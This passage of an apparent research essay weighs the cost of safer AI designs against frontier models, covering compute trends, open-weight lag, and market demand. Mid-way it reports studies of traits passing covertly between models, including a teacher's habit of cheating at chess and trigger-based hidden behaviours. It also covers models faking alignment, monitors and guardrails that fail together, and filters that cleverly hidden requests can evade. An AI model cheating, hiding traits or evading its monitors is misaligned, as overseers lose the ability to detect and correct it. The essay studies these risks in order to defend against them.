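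The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizons were doubling about every four months. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its tests can no longer track the best models closely. Neither the index nor the time horizons can supply the $f$ in the parity formula, because they don't measure what the improvement cost.

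### How much of the frontier's progress is bought

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what AI companies gain by spending more from what they gain by using better methods. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and an estimate of the computation used in training. They then fitted the equation

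$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing and $c$ is the training computation. The term $\delta$ depends only on when a model came out, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term $\nu$ depends on the developer and captures its "secret sauce", such as better data or private training methods. Whatever is peculiar to a single model ends up in $\varepsilon$.

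The fitted $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so a developer whose model scores 50% could expect about 69% with ten times the computation. Dividing another term by $\beta_c$ gives the equivalent increase in computation, in powers of ten. Shared progress, for example, has a $\delta$ of 0.69, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5.

| What changed or differed | Size | What a poorly funded challenger can get |
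|---|---|---|
| Computation behind the top-scoring model | Nearly 5,000-fold growth | Nothing, unless its budget grows too |
| Efficiency gains shared by the field | 7.5-fold | All of it, if its design can use the same methods |
| Efficiency of different developers | Up to 61-fold | Some of it, by finding or copying good methods |
| Efficiency of models from the same developer | 41-fold | Some of it, by trial and error |
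| Computation needed for a score of 15% | 50-fold fall among major developers, nearly 8,000-fold with small ones included | Cheap systems for easy work |

Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first part of the period, with 30%, and GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last part, with 85%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the extra computation alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its computation less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

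Higher spending lets the leading developers reach a higher capability, but it does not make any given capability cheaper, so it does not change the cost ratio. The developers of a safe design could therefore use every published improvement and keep their cost ratio constant, yet fall further behind because their budget grew more slowly. Pilz and colleagues gave faster growth in spending as one reason the leaders' advantage may grow, and on these figures spending accounts for most of the frontier's advance.

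The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. OpenAI has not published the computation used for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate. When they left out all such estimates, the best recent model was DeepSeek V3, and the growth fell to about 80-fold. The starting point, Llama 2 70B, is also low. GPT-4 was already available when Meta released that model, and had used about 26 times as much computation by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about 190-fold. The conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin, because even 80-fold is much more than the 7.5-fold from shared progress.

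The 7.5-fold gain was also uneven over time. In the fitted equation, models from late 2024 and early 2025 are no more efficient than those from the period just before, so all of the measured shared progress came earlier. The estimates are too imprecise to show that progress stopped, and they are a poor basis for calculating a yearly rate.

The differences between developers are more encouraging. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much out of their computation as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the data are too noisy to show any advantage over small developers, so the companies at the frontier may not owe their position to methods nobody else has. But every major developer's estimate was above the small developers' average, and a safe design's developers would probably start small.

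The largest fall in cost came at a very low level of capability. Among the major developers' models that scored at least 15%, the one trained with the least computation was at first Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth as much. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining the rest, and the figure leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues mention the 8,000-fold fall without publishing the analysis behind it. A safe design that shared these gains could become cheap enough for simple jobs, but standard models would become cheaper by the same factor.

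All of this concerns models that answer without first reasoning at length. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much computation those models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale still mattered most. The estimate of shared progress on a test of difficult mathematics also rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

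### Methods that only pay off at scale

The equation assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of their computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by taking a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's leading language models, and removing its modern improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation, and all of them together made the model less than ten times more efficient. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

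They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, the gap was about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a 352-fold gain, and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help developers with larger budgets more. For a very small model, a decade of better algorithms might yield only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

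A poorly funded challenger can therefore gain little from a new method, even if it reads about the method the day a rival publishes it. In the parity formula, some progress that looks shared belongs in $u$ until the challenger can afford to train at the same scale.

The LSTM's record also shows that a cost ratio can grow without any new discovery. Suppose that each design's error falls as a power of its training computation, with exponent $a_s$ for the safe design and $a_f$ for the frontier design. The ratio of the computation they need for equal performance then changes with the frontier's computation $C_f$ as

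$$R \propto C_f^{\,a_f/a_s - 1}.$$

The ratio stays the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but grows as frontier developers build bigger systems if the safe design's exponent is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that the LSTM's disadvantage a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. If a safe design had the same weakness and needed ten times as much computation as its rival in a small test, it would need about 110 times as much as its rival at a thousand times the scale.

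The transformer, however, replaced earlier designs because its exponent was better. A safe design with a better exponent than today's models would catch up with them as it was scaled up. Nobody has shown that any safe design has one, but small experiments might not reveal it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method can look unimpressive, or even harmful, until it is tested at scale. For instance, the overhead of Madsen and colleagues' concept layer looked prohibitive in their smallest model and slight in their largest. A safety group with a small budget may therefore be unable to find out whether its design scales better than today's models.

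These results call for caution because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. Mertens and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in the value of extra computation between 2022 and 2025. Both findings can be right, because developers had switched to transformers years before the first model in that study came out.

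The results also make $f$ harder to measure, because the estimate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no efficiency gain when measured against a simpler transformer. A safe design built on transformers should therefore be compared with recent models, and the rate it has to beat may be lower than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress.

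### Followers that stay a few months behind

Companies that publish their models' parameters have much less computing power than the leaders, but they have stayed fairly close behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of these open-weight models at three months, or 7 points on its index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag since January had been four months, or 8 points.

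The followers managed this on far smaller budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on the index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

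Open-weight models thus show that a follower can hold its position behind a fast-moving frontier, but they have not shown that it can close the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Epoch AI similarly finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

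The real lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the outside companies that run open models for testers may run them badly, which could explain part of the difference. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

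Developers of a safe design would find it harder to follow the frontier as closely as open-weight developers do. Open-weight developers build and train transformers much as the leaders do, so they can adopt almost any improvement they learn about. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next advance. Followers can also use distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. Developers of a design with a different training objective can copy fewer of the leaders' methods and may have no use for their models' answers.

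ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind without such copying. That is probably a better guide than the four-month lag to how far behind an independent safe design would be, though it still assumes the design is as efficient as the leaders'.

Leading companies could also become better at keeping secrets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that private data, or methods that suit only one company's models and chips, could slow followers substantially. Followers would still improve as long as the field shared some of its progress, but they would lag further behind.

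### A readable design and its compute penalty

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a useful test because they change the network itself. During training, Gao and colleagues repeatedly set all but the strongest connections to zero, until as few as one in a thousand remained. The parts of the network that performed a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. For example, one model used only nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark.

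This clarity requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary network needs, and much of the increase comes from the chips. A modern graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Zeros scattered at random through a block still take up room in it, so most of the arithmetic is wasted. A chip designed to skip the zeros would need extra wiring to bring each remaining number to the right place, and could not fit as much arithmetic into the same area. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it impossible for these networks to match ordinary ones in hardware efficiency.

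Other parts of the penalty look easier to reduce. Many neurons stop responding to any input during training, and better ways of restarting them would waste less computation. The training program also calculates changes to every possible connection but keeps only a tiny fraction of them. Software that avoided this work would help, but Gao and colleagues put it off because reorganising their code for it would have slowed their experiments. A chip feature that skips two zeros in every group of four numbers could at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues are also interested in combining sparse connections with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

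According to the parity formula, sparse models would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast each year as ordinary ones to remove a 100-fold penalty in five years, and four times as fast to remove a 1,000-fold penalty. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress of roughly threefold a year. A small research group would thus have to use everything the field discovers and also make its own discoveries at about the same pace as the field.

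Gao and colleagues do not expect readable models to improve faster than the frontier. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to learn from them what to look for in larger systems. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency of training readable models. Researchers could find ways to train them more efficiently, or they could extract readable circuits from existing ordinary models.

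In early experiments with the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to produce the other type. They suggest using this method for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, because explaining everything a frontier model does would cost too much. The sparse model would then be used to inspect the frontier model and would no longer have to match its performance.

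Later work supports the claim that these networks are readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can understand a substantial fraction of the remaining connections individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### What a safe-design budget buys

LawZero's CAD 300 million in government funding (a little over US$200 million) is less than 1% of what Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost to train, and LawZero cannot spend all of the money on training.

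Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's computation has as much as the frontier had a little over three years earlier. If its design also needs ten times as much computation for the same result, the lag is nearly five years. Its models would still be better than the leaders' models were back then, because it could use newer algorithms, but Gundlach's results suggest that it would not get the full benefit of those algorithms.

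Even staying a hundredfold behind the leaders in computing power would be expensive. Pilz and colleagues found that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, so increasing computation 4.1-fold a year requires spending about 2.9 times as much each year. At that rate, a $200 million training budget would have to reach about $5 billion after three years. The open-weight companies have shown that a developer can follow closely with roughly a tenth of a leader's computing power, but nobody has shown that a developer can do so with a hundredth, or with a design that the leaders do not use.

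### Whether automated research would help the challenger

AI systems that do AI research could change these rates. If they made everyone's progress $k$ times as fast, the time to parity would become

$$T = \frac{\ln R_0}{k(s-f)}.$$

If progress on a safe design and on the frontier sped up equally, a design that was already gaining would catch up sooner. With a tenfold cost ratio, and costs falling fifteenfold a year against the frontier's tenfold, a threefold speed-up would cut the wait from 5.7 years to 1.9. But a design that was losing ground would fall behind three times as fast, and one that was keeping pace would stay the same distance behind.

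Small teams might gain more from cheap labour than large ones. LawZero wants about 200 staff, so a few thousand capable AI researchers would change its work far more than they would change OpenAI's. Safe designs also have a backlog of problems that few people have worked on. The software changes that Gao and colleagues put off, for example, need a lot of engineering but probably no great insight. Thousands of engineers have worked on frontier designs for years, so the easiest improvements to those designs may already have been made.

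The leaders have advantages of their own. They can use their best models for research before outsiders have access to them. They also have more computing power to run AI researchers and test their ideas. If progress is limited by how many experiments a team can run, a small team could end up with thousands of promising proposals and without the computing power to find out which ones work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of Gundlach's finding to show how automation could fail to help a developer who lacks computing power. In its model, capability is

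$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the available algorithms and $T$, in this formula only, is training computation. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$, and after that a developer needs more computation to benefit from them.

If a leader has 100 units of computation, a challenger has one, and $A$ starts at 1, the leader's capability is 100 and the challenger's is 1. If automated research then raises $A$ to 100 and everyone can use the new algorithms, the leader's capability rises to 10,000, while the challenger's stays at 1 despite having the same algorithms.

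The same work offers a more hopeful explanation of why past improvements favoured large models. Developers were rapidly increasing their computing power, so they may have looked mainly for methods that worked well at large scale. If so, there could be good methods for small computing budgets that nobody has tried hard to find, and a safe design's developers could have their automated researchers look for them.

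## Whether safety survives when a design is built from frontier models

Developers of a safe design can avoid most of this race by building on frontier models. They then trail the frontier only by the design's overhead and the time it takes to refit the design to a new model. But this helps only if they can use a model's capability without inheriting its dangerous tendencies.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suspects that recent misbehaviour by AI agents comes from reinforcement learning as well as from the drives that models pick up by imitating people. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, and after training ends the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded. Anyone who retrains such a model has to undo both effects. Using only the model's answers to train another system may not be safer, because answers can pass on traits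 that have nothing to do with their content.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect and called it subliminal learning. For example, they instructed one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a second copy, the student, on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

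Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher that gave malicious answers. Its students also gave more harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some references to the traits slipped through the filter. Cloud replies that even the model that produced the numbers cannot match them to the traits better than chance.

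The effect mainly occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model. Alibaba's Qwen model did not acquire a preference for owls when trained on numbers from GPT-4.1. Cloud's explanation is that training a network to be more like a near-copy of itself in one respect also makes it more like that copy in others.

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones.

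*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amount of data also matters. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reported the effect without LoRA too. The effect is therefore not limited to one method, although the cheap retraining that a small safety group would probably choose is especially prone to it.

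Tests can easily miss a trait that a student model inherits from its teacher. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instructions during training. When tested, the student named wolves 50% of the time with those instructions but only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday questions.

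*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complicated than a love of owls, again with the same base model for teacher and student. In one experiment, an AI agent played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. The students had trained only on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated.

| Teacher's trait | Without such a teacher | Student |
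|---|---|---|
| Naming a certain animal or tree | 12% | Over 60% |
| Counting the letters in a phrase correctly | 27% | 60% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 11% | 58% |

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on part of an entirely new skill and a habit that appeared only in response to a trigger. They call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training. Some of their methods were unusual. For example, the student models in the chess experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

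A Predictor that LawZero trained from scratch would share no base model with any frontier system, so hidden traits should mostly not pass to it. But an AI system would probably have to do much of the sorting of the Predictor's training data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

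That kind of transfer may be easier to detect. Feng and colleagues report that in one such case, people and AI judges could often find faint traces of the teacher's preference by reading the data. Signals passed between copies of the same model are harder to detect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits would miss these signals, but they also found a statistical pattern in how such data changes a model, which might become the basis for a better test.

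Proof checkers are the least exposed to a model's bad traits, because the kernel contains nothing learned from the model whose proofs it checks. A bad trait could still affect any part of a program that the specification does not cover.

### Safety methods that fail together

If no single protection is reliable, developers can use several. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

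A small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining methods. Suppose there is a 2% chance of some condition that defeats all ten methods at once, such as the model having learned to fake good behaviour. The chance of total failure is then at least 2%, which is 200 million times what it would be if the methods failed independently. Making each method more reliable in other conditions would hardly change it. Dung and Mai therefore think that researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

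This is the main reason they find Scientist AI attractive. However, they had in mind a system trained from scratch in a new way. They consider it conceivable that developers could combine Scientist AI with standard training, but say this would need substantial research. Their reasons for thinking that it avoids four common weaknesses do not all carry over to a version made by retraining a frontier model:

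| Weakness | Scientist AI trained from scratch | Scientist AI retrained from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns early to fake agreement with its developers | Avoided, because it has no goals to hide | Possible, if the frontier model already has goals |
| Training on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many areas | Avoided, because it skips the usual first stage of training | Possible, because the frontier model has been through that stage |
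| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Avoided, because it needs no training in good behaviour | Possible, because its safety depends on the retraining |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Avoided, because it does not rely on such judgements | Probably avoided, if the retraining does not rely on them either |

The middle column gives Dung and Mai's assessment, and the last column applies their reasoning to a case they did not assess. By that reasoning, retraining could bring back three of the four weaknesses. A guardrail retrained from the same base model as the agent it monitors might also inherit the agent's bad traits.

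Training from scratch does not guarantee safety either. LawZero's Predictor would still learn from human writing, so whether it avoids acquiring human drives depends on how well the sorting works. Dung and Mai add that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a system without goals might be able to manipulate people into giving it more power.

### Why use the untrusted system at all?

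*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem for guardrails that share nothing with the agent they watch. If the guardrail is much weaker than the agent, it cannot reliably stop everything harmful. If it is just as capable, it probably costs about as much to run, and it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

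Ball and colleagues support the first half with proofs that rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. They show that for some AI models, any filter that does much less computation than the model will fail to tell some dangerous requests from innocent ones. Roughly, someone can hide the dangerous part of a request so that only a system with the model's computing power can uncover it. They also prove that when the harm in a model's answer is itself hard to recognise, a filter that checks answers may miss it, even if the filter does more computation than the model.

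The proofs show that such models can exist, but not how common they are. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in a contrived way. They argue, however, that weaknesses that once looked equally artificial have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

LawZero does not seem to have answered the dilemma directly, but its published work suggests several replies. One is that the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* only answers questions, so it could be as capable as an agent without being able to replace it. But LawZero also wants to eventually build its own agent from the Predictor, and people would then no longer need the untrusted agent. In this, LawZero largely accepts the point made by Ball and colleagues.

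LawZero could also argue that a guardrail as capable as the agent could still be much cheaper to run, because it needs only two predictions for each action. But this doesn't reduce the cost of training the guardrail, and it helps less when predicting the harm is the hardest part of the job.

A third reply is that the guardrail would work alongside other controls. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a Predictor that estimates whether a proposed software update would fix a fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate controls check whether the agent has permission to make the change, and a person may have to approve it. These controls do not need to be as intelligent as the agent. They add the most protection if they fail under different conditions from the Predictor, but Lu and Bengio claim only that they are partly independent.

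Companies already use untrusted agents, and a guardrail that stops most harmful actions is better than none. The proofs rule out only perfect filters. This is a good argument for selling guardrails now, but a Predictor still needs to be trained at frontier scale.

### Access to the strongest models

The developers of a safe design also need permission to use the models they want to build on. Leading companies limit how others can use their models' answers to train competing systems, and sometimes don't release their strongest models at all. Most outsiders who want to retrain a model have to start with an open-weight one.

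If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, as Epoch AI estimated, and refitting takes another six, a safe design built from them will be ten months behind. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, the frontier model can then handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as the safe design can. With immediate access to the frontier model, only the refitting delay would remain, and the factor would be about 2.8. If the design used open-weight models and companies also kept their best models to themselves for six months before release, it would be 16 months behind the best existing model, and the factor would be 16.

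OpenAI offers a partial alternative by letting customers retrain some of its models on its own computers, as Cloud and colleagues did. But Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose its retraining method. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing only the method could raise the rate at which students named the teacher's animal from 3% to 87%. A safety developer who does not know the method therefore cannot tell how much of the original model's character will remain.

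Ball and colleagues note that outsiders cannot independently audit secret models, and conclude from their proofs that a filter cannot make a model safe without access to the model's internal workings. If they are right, the company that owns a model is much better placed than an outsider to build a safe design from it. Dung and Mai expect private frontier companies to be unwilling to accept a high safety tax, and suggest publicly funded projects instead. Such a project could have the money and the motive to build a safe design, but it would still need a frontier company's permission to use its model.

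### Properties that disappear in the next model

A company can also release a new model that lacks something the safe design depended on. For example, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a guardrail might check that reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this reasoning had become less readable in GPT-6 Astra. A guardrail that relied on it would have become less effective even if nobody had changed it.

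Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of losing a property that a safe design needs. If a new model comes out every six months, the chance that the property survives two and a half years, or five models, is $0.9^5$, about 59%. If the design needs three such properties and they disappear independently, the chance that all three survive is about 21%.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why a design is safer when it depends on as few of the model's properties as possible. Proof checking is again the best design by this measure, because the model only has to produce valid proofs and the checker can reject any that are wrong. Retraining is the worst, because developers have to establish again for each new base model that it removed the dangerous tendencies and not just the signs of them.

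When a new frontier model lacks a property that a design's safety depends on, the developers have to redesign the safe parts before they can refit them, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Until then, they can keep the older model and fall further behind the frontier, or move to the new one without that property.

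## Whether buyers stop paying for more AI capability

A safe design that stays on an older model loses customers only if they would pay for a more capable one. Many might not, if AI already offers more than most of them can use, as disk drives did in the 1980s.

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models through one connection. It measures use in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, who can change models unusually easily, so when they stay with an old model, that is stronger evidence that they prefer it than it would be elsewhere.

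### What buyers chose in 2025

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, matched OpenRouter's records with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. In January 2025, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on the index. By the end of the year, the median was 0.44. Over those months, the average price stayed near $1 per million tokens read and between $2 and $4 per million written.

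The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers could have saved a great deal by staying at that level of capability, but they moved to better models and kept paying about as much per token as before. This suggests they still wanted more capability.

But in December 2025, about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less, when the top score was above 0.7. The average score also varied by type of work, from 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science to 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues infer that the extra capability of frontier models is not worth its price for many uses. This is a weaker claim than oversupply, because people who translate documents might still choose the better model if it cost the same.

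The evidence on price is harder to interpret. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about 1.5 times as much. The study concludes that demand barely responds to price. However, expensive models are usually better, so the comparison mixes the effects of price and quality.

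Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so capability was identical. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that charged 10% more lost about 10% of its use. The estimate measures how readily people switch between sellers of one product, and some of the switching was automatic because OpenRouter's software can pick the seller partly on price. Neither study measures what buyers would pay for a more capable model, but together they suggest that buyers care about price mainly when they see no difference between the products.

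### How quickly users move

In an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that use of new models rises quickly and levels off within weeks. The ten most used models of December 2025 had about 60% of the market, and none had existed in February.

Much of this movement stays within one company's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models barely fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but well short of the frontier, replaced little use of other models and seems to have attracted new work.

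Some users keep using an older model after a new one is released. Demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, stayed substantial after its successor came out. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may cost more than it appears to, or that developers have built their software around the old one. It is also possible that the old model was good enough, and usage data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

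Companies also try more suppliers than they rely on. According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which uses transactions from more than 70,000 businesses, 52% of those that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both. But Demirer and colleagues found that, among Microsoft's cloud customers that used several models in June 2025, most concentrated over 90% of their use on one. On OpenRouter, the average account uses its main model for 79% of its tokens, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). A safe design could therefore get a trial fairly easily, but taking over a customer's main work would be much harder.

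Aubakirova and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a trailing design would keep the customers it won. They grouped users by the month they first tried a model and tracked how many stayed active. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still active five months later. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users stayed at close to that rate. The researchers propose that users become attached to the first model that solves a problem they could not solve before, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick arrived when other models could already do the same things.

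If so, a safe design that reaches each capability after frontier models do will rarely be the first to solve a problem. But the first people to try a new model may be its keenest users. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost users quickly but was still among the most used models on the platform, so a good-enough model can sell well without loyal customers as long as new ones keep coming.

### Where the tokens and the money went in 2026

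In 2026 use shifted towards cheap models, many of them Chinese. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* reports an 18-fold rise in OpenRouter's monthly tokens over 11 months, with Chinese models ahead almost every day from 19 March. They still processed 111 of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These figures exclude direct purchases from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the American share of the whole market is certainly larger.

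Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which its customers use AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August.

| Models on Vercel's gateway | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| All models, August 2026: open-weight | 56% | 14% |
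| All models, August 2026: closed | 44% | 86% |
| OpenAI models, 4–16 September: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 71% |
| OpenAI models, 4–16 September: Luna and Nano | Over 54% | About 8% |

By these figures, customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight models, and at least 18 times as much for OpenAI's two premium models as for Luna and Nano. A developer whose safe design won the low-priced work would gain a lot of experience but very little money to spend on catching up.

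The average price per token on the gateway fell by 23% in August, its third monthly fall in a row. Among teams that were already heavy users in July, the median cost per token fell by only 7.6%, so much of the average fall probably came from new customers, or from a few very large ones moving bulk work to cheap models. The average fall is therefore weak evidence that buyers have stopped paying for more capability, although it might be the first sign of a change from 2025, when OpenRouter's customers used falling prices to buy better models.

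Customers also switched both to cheaper models and to more expensive ones. Nine out of ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them switched to Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. Opus 5 was newer, so they may have given up little or no capability. In September, GPT-6 Astra went on sale at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. Many buyers leave an expensive model as soon as a cheaper one is good enough, but enough of them will still pay double for a new model to keep frontier models profitable to sell.

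Leading developers' revenue suggests the same, although the figures are unaudited and most come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The technology writer Azeem Azhar, interviewed in excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, put the whole industry's annualised revenue at $175 billion as of June 2026. His total includes what AI companies pay for computing power to train models, so it overstates what ordinary buyers spend.

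Revenue can also grow even if no buyer wants more capability. If a company signs up twice as many customers for the same model, its revenue doubles. Spending on Astra and on Anthropic's more expensive models is better evidence of demand for capability than total revenue.

### Enough capability, or no way to use it

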